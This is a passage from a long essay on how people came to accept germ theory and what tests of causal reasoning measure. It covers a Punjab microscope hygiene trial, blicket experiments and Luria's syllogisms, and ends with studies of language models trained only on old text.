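The women saw roughly what Leeuwenhoek had seen. The microscope session showed them that microbes exist in dung and dirty water, but it did not cover disease or hygiene. In the lesson that followed, they had to take the teacher's word that some microbes cause diarrhoea, the part that took Koch's generation so much work to establish. So checking one part of the story for themselves seems to have made them readier to believe the rest.

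Other explanations are possible. The microscope group had twice as much teaching, and an impressive instrument may have raised the teachers' prestige. However, the programme changed women's answers most on the questions closest to microbes, such as whether you can tell that your hands are clean by looking at them. This suggests that the content of the session mattered. Researchers could test this by having another group spend an equally long session looking at cloth and salt crystals through the microscope.

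The programme may also have helped women who never took part. After 16 months the surveyors visited 1,497 female relatives who said they had not attended. Those in the households of the microscope group scored 0.15 points higher on hygiene than those in the households of the third group, nearly the same gain as the participants. The estimate is rough, and some relatives may just have used the new soap, but others had presumably heard about the microbes from a daughter or sister-in-law. Gavi's *How a peep through a microscope changed health-seeking behaviours in Pakistan* describes a more recent programme in which health workers show mothers live germs from their own homes.

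### Why believers in Unani medicine changed less

Bennett and colleagues also asked the women whether "hot" or "cold" foods cause diarrhoea, and whether withholding food or breast milk is a good treatment. The microscope and lesson raised hygiene by 0.25 points among women who had agreed with at most one of these ideas before the trial, but by only 0.08 among those who had agreed with more.

The researchers explain this with a standard model of learning. When a lesson tells someone that hygiene is more useful than they thought, their estimate changes by

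*s* / (*s* + *p*) × (lesson's estimate − old estimate)

where *p* measures how sure they were of the old estimate and *s* measures how credible they find the lesson. Suppose a woman thinks washing prevents 10 in every 100 cases of diarrhoea, and the lesson puts it at 40. If *s* and *p* are equal, she moves halfway, to 25. If the microscope makes the lesson three times as credible, she moves to 32.5. If Unani medicine makes her three times as sure of her old opinion, she moves only to 17.5.

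Unani medicine might instead have made her think that washing prevents no diarrhoea, without making her any more certain. She would then move from 0 to 20, a bigger change than from 10 to 25, because she had more to learn. Since the believers changed less, the researchers infer that Unani medicine made them more certain. On this account, the believers were reasoning no worse than the other women, but they already trusted a rival explanation.

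The evidence for the difference is weaker than Bennett implies by writing, in a summary for GlobalDev, that women with strong beliefs "barely responded". Once the researchers adjust for testing several outcomes, a gap in hygiene this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if beliefs made no difference.

The results for children's growth are statistically stronger but hard to believe. Among children whose mothers had weak Unani beliefs, those in the microscope group were about one standard deviation heavier and taller for their age than those in the third group. The children of strong believers showed no benefit. Other successful hygiene programmes produced gains of around 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody had measured these children before the trial, so some of the difference may already have existed. The lesson alone also appeared to help the children of weak believers, by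 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is odd if it hardly changed their mothers' hygiene.

### Knowing and washing

Handwashing also depends on having soap and water within reach. UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) reports that 1.7 billion people have no place at home to wash their hands with soap and water. Daily Guardian's *1 in 4 people still lack safe drinking water* adds that 611 million of them have no handwashing facility at all.

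These figures count facilities, and people who have one don't always use it. Jennyfer Wolf and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people worldwide washed their hands with soap on about 26 per cent of the occasions when they might have touched faeces. In regions where most homes had somewhere to wash, and where nearly everyone has heard of germs, the figure was only about half.

Hospital staff know far more about germs than most people and usually have a sink or alcohol rub nearby. Yet when Vicki Erasmus and colleagues reviewed 96 hospital studies in 2010, they found that staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40 per cent of the occasions when they should have. The figure was 32 per cent for doctors and 48 per cent for nurses. In a 2019 review of intensive care units, Kathryn Lambe and colleagues found an average of about 60 per cent. Even these figures may be too high, because people tend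 to wash more when somebody is watching.

Erasmus and colleagues also found that staff cleaned their hands 47 per cent of the time after touching a patient but only 21 per cent of the time before. Germ theory gives a good reason to wash both before and after. But washing beforehand mainly protects the patient, while washing afterwards also protects the person who washes and is prompted by disgust as well. Besides explaining why students should wash, Semmelweis's clinic dismissed some of those who neglected to.

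### Germs alongside other causes

The women in Punjab did not replace one theory with another. Three months after the programme, fewer women in the microscope group thought that withholding breast milk was a good treatment for diarrhoea, but by 16 months this difference had disappeared. The belief that "hot" foods cause diarrhoea, which 93 per cent of the comparison group held, never changed. Even so, the women in the microscope group were cleaner. Before the trial, belief in Unani ideas was almost unrelated to how much a woman knew about hygiene.

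Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman found something similar in South Africa in 2008. They questioned 366 people, from five-year-olds to adults, in two Sesotho-speaking communities where both modern medicine and traditional healers were available. Most participants accepted biological explanations of illnesses such as AIDS, but many also accepted witchcraft as a cause. Adults endorsed witchcraft explanations more than children did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people relied on them only until they learned more biology.

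The two explanations can answer different questions. A virus explains how a man got AIDS, while witchcraft might explain why he met an infected woman and his brother didn't. Germ theory is compatible with this, because most microbes are necessary for a disease but not sufficient. It does little to explain why one person in a family falls ill and another stays well, and "chance" is not a satisfying answer. People who accept that viruses cause colds still tell their children not to go out with wet hair, and nineteenth-century doctors similarly combined contagion and foul air in their explanations of disease.

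Holding both explanations does no harm if they lead to compatible advice. A woman can avoid "hot" foods and also wash her hands. But the usual Unani treatment for diarrhoea is to take less food and liquid, while modern treatment replaces the lost liquid, and a mother can't do both for the same child.

### Deference or good reasoning?

If people believe in germs because others do, one could call the belief mere deference. A child in Vienna in 1840 who was as good at recognizing consensus as a child today would have believed that bad air caused disease. Children also believe in Santa Claus because adults tell them he exists, even though the adults know he doesn't.

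Levy thinks deference is often the right response to knowledge too complex for one person to check. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food while crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha people gave their party cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers then tried to make the cakes themselves, but ground the seeds without roasting them first. Roasting would have looked pointless to anyone who analysed the recipe, but Levy says that skipping it left toxins in the flour. The only survivor was a man who accepted more help.

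Levy also cites experiments on copying. When an adult demonstrated an inefficient way to pull in sweets with a rake, chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while children tended to copy the adult. But children don't copy everything. Those who saw an adult switch on a light with her head often did the same, but far fewer did so if her hands had been occupied, presumably because that explained why she hadn't used them. In another study, adults copied pointless steps unless they heard that the demonstrator was a novice. So people adjust their trust to what they know about the source, even when they can't judge the method.

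This is close to Hardwig's requirement that a layman have good reasons to think the expert has done the work. Small children have few such reasons beyond their parents' record on other matters. An adult may have better reasons, such as having seen antibiotics cure an infection or knowing that researchers build careers by finding each other's mistakes. The women in Punjab did not believe whatever a teacher told them, since the lesson alone hardly changed their hygiene, but they responded when they could check one of the claims.

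That was sensible, but the same kind of demonstration could have supported a false theory. In 1916 Page could have shown them the corkscrew organism he had seen in the stools of pellagra patients, and they would have had no way to tell that it did not cause the disease. Good judgement about whom to trust can't protect people from an error that all the trustworthy sources share. It is also a different skill from finding a cause, and someone who has good reasons to believe their doctor about germs may never have reasoned about infection themselves.

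## What tests of one person's causal reasoning measure

Before germ theory, an excellent reasoner could easily have believed in miasma all their life. Such ignorance is therefore weak evidence about a person's reasoning ability under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs.

### What not finding a cause tells us

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a person is an excellent reasoner, divided by its probability if the person is an average one. The odds that the person is excellent rather than average, after seeing the evidence, are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

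Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one excellent reasoner in a million would have found germ theory before 1850, and one average reasoner in ten million. The likelihood ratio for not finding it is

0.999999 / 0.9999999 ≈ 0.9999991

If someone thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a farmer in 1700 was an excellent reasoner, learning that the farmer had not discovered germ theory should lower that estimate only to 0.9999991 per cent.

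The exact numbers hardly matter. If an excellent reasoner has a probability *p* of success, the ratio for failure is at least 1 − *p*, however poor everybody else's chances are. Even if one excellent reasoner in a hundred would have succeeded, the ratio would be at least 0.99. The invented numbers also overstate the chance of success. Perhaps 100 billion people had lived by 1850. If one in a hundred of them was an excellent reasoner, those numbers imply that about 11,000 people should have found germ theory by then, but nobody had.

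Success is much better evidence than failure. In the example its likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability that the person is an excellent reasoner from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The probability is still low because average reasoners are so common that most discoverers would be average. If excellent reasoners were a thousand times as likely to succeed as average ones, the probability after a success would be about 91 per cent, but we would still learn almost nothing from a failure.

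The same calculation works for people alive today. In a country where almost every child goes to school, perhaps 999 in 1,000 excellent reasoners know that germs cause infections, and 990 in 1,000 average ones. Knowing it has a ratio of about 1.01, so it is almost no evidence of ability. Not knowing it may also be weak evidence, even though its ratio of 0.1 looks like a strong sign of poor reasoning, because someone in such a country who has never heard of germs probably missed school, possibly for a reason unrelated to ability. In the villages of southern Punjab, where few women had been to school, a woman's ignorance of microbes would mostly show that nobody had taught her.

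### Doctors on the same wards

A farmer in 1700 had practically no chance of working out germ theory, but some people had a good chance of working out at least part of it. Semmelweis's colleagues saw the same wards and deaths as he did, and most of them never suspected that their own hands were the cause. So individual differences seem to matter.

The same formula shows why they do matter here. Suppose that half of excellent reasoners and one in twenty average reasoners in a Viennese doctor's position would have worked out that hands carried the fever. The ratio for failure is then 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. If you had put the chance that a certain colleague was an excellent reasoner at 20 per cent, learning that the colleague had failed would lower it to about 12 per cent, a real but modest change.

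It is also hard to say which ability the colleagues lacked. Semmelweis ran the maternity clinic from day to day, had access to the hospital's records, and had just lost a friend to an infected wound. A colleague who reasoned equally well but treated skin diseases had little reason to read the clinic's registers. Semmelweis was also unusually persistent, which is different from being good at inference. And the doctors who disagreed with him were right about some things, such as Braun's claim that childbed fever has more than one cause.

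To learn how much people differ in reasoning, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and the same reason to care about it. Psychologists try to do this in the laboratory.

### The blicket detector

In *Detecting blickets* (2000), Alison Gopnik and David Sobel used a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects on it. They showed children aged two to four that an object called a "blicket" set it off, then tried other objects on the machine and asked which were blickets. Sometimes an object that set off the machine looked quite different from the first blicket, while one that looked the same did nothing. Even the youngest children sometimes went by what an object did rather than how it looked. They rarely chose an object that had merely been nearby when the machine lit up.

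In a later experiment by Gopnik, Sobel and others, block A set off the machine by itself and block B did not. The two blocks together then set it off twice, so the machine had lit up in two of the three trials with B on it. Preschoolers mostly said that A was a blicket and B wasn't. When B instead set off the machine by itself in two of three trials, they were much more willing to call it a blicket. So they were using something like Mill's method of difference, rather than just counting how often the machine lit up with B on it.

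*The Blicket Within* cites this experiment, in which the children did not know how the machine worked, as evidence that preschoolers, like adults, can infer causes from patterns without knowing the mechanism. Gopnik (2021) writes that even very young children learn causal models from data. Toddlers may do so less fully than adults, because they do not always try to bring about an event that they can predict from what comes before it.

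A child's existing beliefs also affect what the child learns from a pattern. In one experiment, researchers gave children evidence that a feeling such as fear could cause a stomach ache. Four- and five-year-olds learned from this evidence, but children of three and a half did not. The younger children did learn from similar evidence about causes that seemed more natural to them. The women in Punjab who already had a firm theory of diarrhoea may have responded similarly to the microscope.

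These experiments show that small children can reason well about causes, but the detector, like the wheel in Lille, is an unusually helpful thing to reason about. If blickets set off the detector only one time in ten, after a three-day delay, in a room full of other objects, hardly any adults would work out which objects were blickets.

### When two causes share an effect

Adults make predictable mistakes even with two causes and one effect. Suppose that several guests fall ill after a picnic, and that either a bad potato salad or a stomach virus could be responsible. Each is present at 20 per cent of picnics, and one has nothing to do with the other. Each makes people ill 90 per cent of the time when it is present, and nothing else does. The probability that the salad was bad then depends on what else you know:

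| What you know | Probability that the salad was bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The guests are ill | 56% |
| The guests are ill and the virus was present | 22% |
| The guests are ill and the virus was absent | 100% |

Once you learn that the virus was there, you no longer need the salad to explain the illness, so your suspicion of the salad falls almost to its original level. Psychologists call this explaining away.

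*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an experiment on this kind of problem that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017. The 48 participants were undergraduates. Some read that living in cities and a lack of interest in religion both make it easier for people to rise in society. They then learned that a certain society had few cities and little social mobility, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to have little interest in religion. Rehder and Waldmann chose subjects that the students knew little about and reversed some of the claims for some students, so that prior knowledge would not help.

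The students understood that an effect is more likely when more of its causes are present, but they explained away too weakly. They also thought that one cause was more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. In the picnic example, they would have suspected the salad more on hearing that a virus was going around, even before anyone fell ill.

This counts as an error because the standard model treats the two causes as unrelated, but Dettki and colleagues don't tell the reader this in the sample problem they print. Outside the laboratory, causes of the same trouble often occur together. In Victorian London, a street with foul air was more likely than others to have foul water, because both were common in poor areas. A student who expects bad things to occur together may be applying a sensible habit to a problem where it counts as an error.

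### Getting the right variables

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), by Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon, reports a more impressive feat of individual reasoning. Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to go round it, and asked for a law that summarised the numbers. The participants did not know what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's third law, that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, and a fifth came very close. Kepler published the law in 1619, after many years of work on the planets.

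A little arithmetic shows how someone might get there, with the Earth's distance and period both set to 1:

| | Distance | Period | Period ÷ distance | Period ÷ distance² | Period² ÷ distance³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 3.09 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

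The first ratio rises with distance and the second falls. So the right power must lie between 1 and 2, and 3/2 is an obvious one to try.

Qin and Simon concluded that people "of ordinary intelligence" can rediscover a law under conditions rather similar to the original discoverer's. By ordinary they meant the intelligence a student needs to do well at a good university, which is above average. The conditions were also not very similar. Participants received only the two columns of data they needed, whereas Kepler first had to work out the distances from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky, as seen from a moving Earth. He also had to suspect that distance and period were worth comparing.

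A table with 40 columns would have contained 780 pairs to choose from, and even searching every pair would fail if the right column were missing. By the 1840s the Vienna hospital had counted births and deaths for decades, but its records didn't show whether the person who examined each woman had just come from an autopsy. Most laboratory tests measure how well people infer a link between given variables, which is a different skill from finding out which variables matter.

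Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, came closer to the second with a toy tank that users programmed with instructions such as "forward 5". Participants first mastered the ordinary keys, then had to discover what an unfamiliar key, RPT, did by writing programs and watching the result. They had no list of possible rules. RPT followed by a number makes the tank repeat that many of its latest instructions once, but most people first assume the number is how many times to repeat something. To find the rule, they had to change their minds about what the number was for.

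Nineteen of the 20 adults found the rule, but only two of the 22 children aged eight to eleven did. Fourteen of the children were certain that they had found it, so at least 12 of those were wrong. Failing at this task, unlike failing to find germ theory, therefore distinguishes one group from the other.

It is less clear whether the children lacked knowledge or reasoning ability. Dunbar and Klahr had trained everyone to the same standard on the other keys, but adults have met many more devices and have more ideas about what a number might do. In a second study, ten adults were asked to list every rule they could think of before trying anything. Those who didn't think of the right one found it only by generalising from their experiments. So a person can reach the answer either by drawing on memory or by generalising from experiments. But the children also failed to check their ideas against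 results they had already seen, which looks more like a fault of reasoning.

Tests can also measure what people are trying to achieve. Dunbar and Klahr cite a 1980 study by Judith Tschirgi, which found that when people want to get rid of a bad result, they change only the thing they suspect, as a good experimenter would. After a good result, they tend to keep the thing they think responsible and change everything else. Adults did this as often as children. Keeping the suspected cause is a poor way to test it, but it makes sense for a cook who thinks honey made a cake delicious and doesn't want to ruin the next one by leaving it out.

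Working with a partner also helps. Okada and Simon (1995), in *Collaborative discovery in a scientific domain*, gave science students a simulated genetics laboratory and had some work alone and others in pairs. The pairs succeeded more often. They spent more time proposing hypotheses and asking each other for explanations, but this helped only if they also ran the crucial experiments. Part of the advantage may be that a pair is more likely to include someone who could solve the problem alone. If one student in four could do so, at least one of two students working separately would solve it about 44 per cent of the time.

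### Luria's white bears

Nearly all of these adults had spent years at school, where people learn to answer odd questions from strangers. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in Uzbekistan who had little or no schooling. The government was then forcing peasants onto collective farms and opening schools, and Luria wanted to know whether this was changing how people thought.

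In one puzzle, Luria told villagers that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. He then asked what colour the bears there were. An unschooled peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. When Luria pressed him, he said that if a man of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear there and told him about it, that man could be believed. Villagers who had been to school briefly, or had worked on a collective farm, mostly answered that the bears were white. Luria concluded that social change had taught them a new, more abstract way of thinking. Soviet officials accused him of insulting the Uzbeks, and he did not publish a full account until the 1970s.

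Later researchers doubted that the unschooled villagers were bad at logic. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner found similar answers in Liberia and pointed out that people who refused such questions often reasoned correctly from their own knowledge. Luria's peasant also reasoned this way. He thought that nobody can speak about a place without having seen it or heard about it from a reliable witness. He had done neither, and Luria had given him no reason to trust Luria as a witness, so he declined to answer.

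The comparison was also confounded, because the schooled villagers differed from the others in their work and their contact with outsiders. Scribner and Michael Cole later separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom read a script of their own that they learn at home. Schooling improved people's answers to logic puzzles, but knowing the Vai script made little difference.

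In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when the researchers set the problem on a distant planet. Since a remark about another planet improved their reasoning, these adults seem to have had the ability already and to have needed to know that the questioner wanted them to pretend. This seems to count against taking Luria's results as a sign that culture supplies some of the machinery of reasoning, as Heyes might.

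Rehder and Waldmann make the same demand in their test, telling participants to "assume you live in a world that works like this" before asking about cities and religion. Luria's peasant might well have answered that he had never lived in such a world. He would have scored badly, and we would have learned very little from his score about how he worked out why a sheep had died.

### Language models with old libraries

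Researchers who test large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, also find it hard to tell reasoning from inherited knowledge. Dettki and colleagues gave Rehder and Waldmann's questions to four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not explain away at all, and linked the two causes more than the students had. The models' answers also varied more with the subject of the question than the students' did, which suggests that they drew on training data about cities or the weather. That data presumably included textbooks on causal inference too, so even the good answers may partly reflect what the textbooks teach. All four models are now old, and their mistakes don't show how well current systems reason.

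One way to separate the two is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, then see whether it can work out something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested ending the training text at 1911 and asking the model for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) considers testing AI systems on whether they can rediscover known breakthroughs.

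Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Zhang's Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of why light knocks electrons out of metal. Usually, though, it produced plausible but unproductive old-fashioned physics. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists Hla's model at about 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, so this failure is weak evidence about larger models.

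Talkie-1930 is bigger, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on English text from before 1931, and a second model of the same design on the modern web. They showed Talkie a few computer programs and asked it to write new ones, which nobody in 1930 had done. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

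Talkie also scored below its twin on standard tests, but when Levine and colleagues removed questions about things unknown in 1930, the gap in factual knowledge roughly halved. They suspect that bad scanning explains some of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books improved only 30 per cent as much as models trained on human transcriptions.

They call such models free of contamination "by construction", but some later text got into Talkie's training data, so it has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. It also doesn't reliably answer as if the year were 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that when he asked it the year 100 times, the median answer was about 1860.

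Even a perfect model of this kind would have more information than a lone reasoner but no way to gather its own. If it were trained on everything in print by 1845, its training text would include the work of Leeuwenhoek, Bassi and Henle, which is more than almost any doctor of the time had read. It could not, however, boil broth in a flask or find out where a widow in Hampstead got her water.

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave ChatGPT Pro a harder version of Qin and Simon's problem. He simulated two planets and recorded the angles at which someone on one of them would see the sun and the other planet, but told the model that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes it had described the motion with combinations of circles, but had not found that the orbits were ellipses. This was one run. Unlike the model, Kepler knew that his data came from the sky, and Panchekha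 admits that hiding the origin of the angles may have made the task too hard.

In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who considers the result a real conceptual advance, although the system built on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Koch also built on other people's ideas, so the system's use of existing ideas is a poor reason to deny that it reasoned well.
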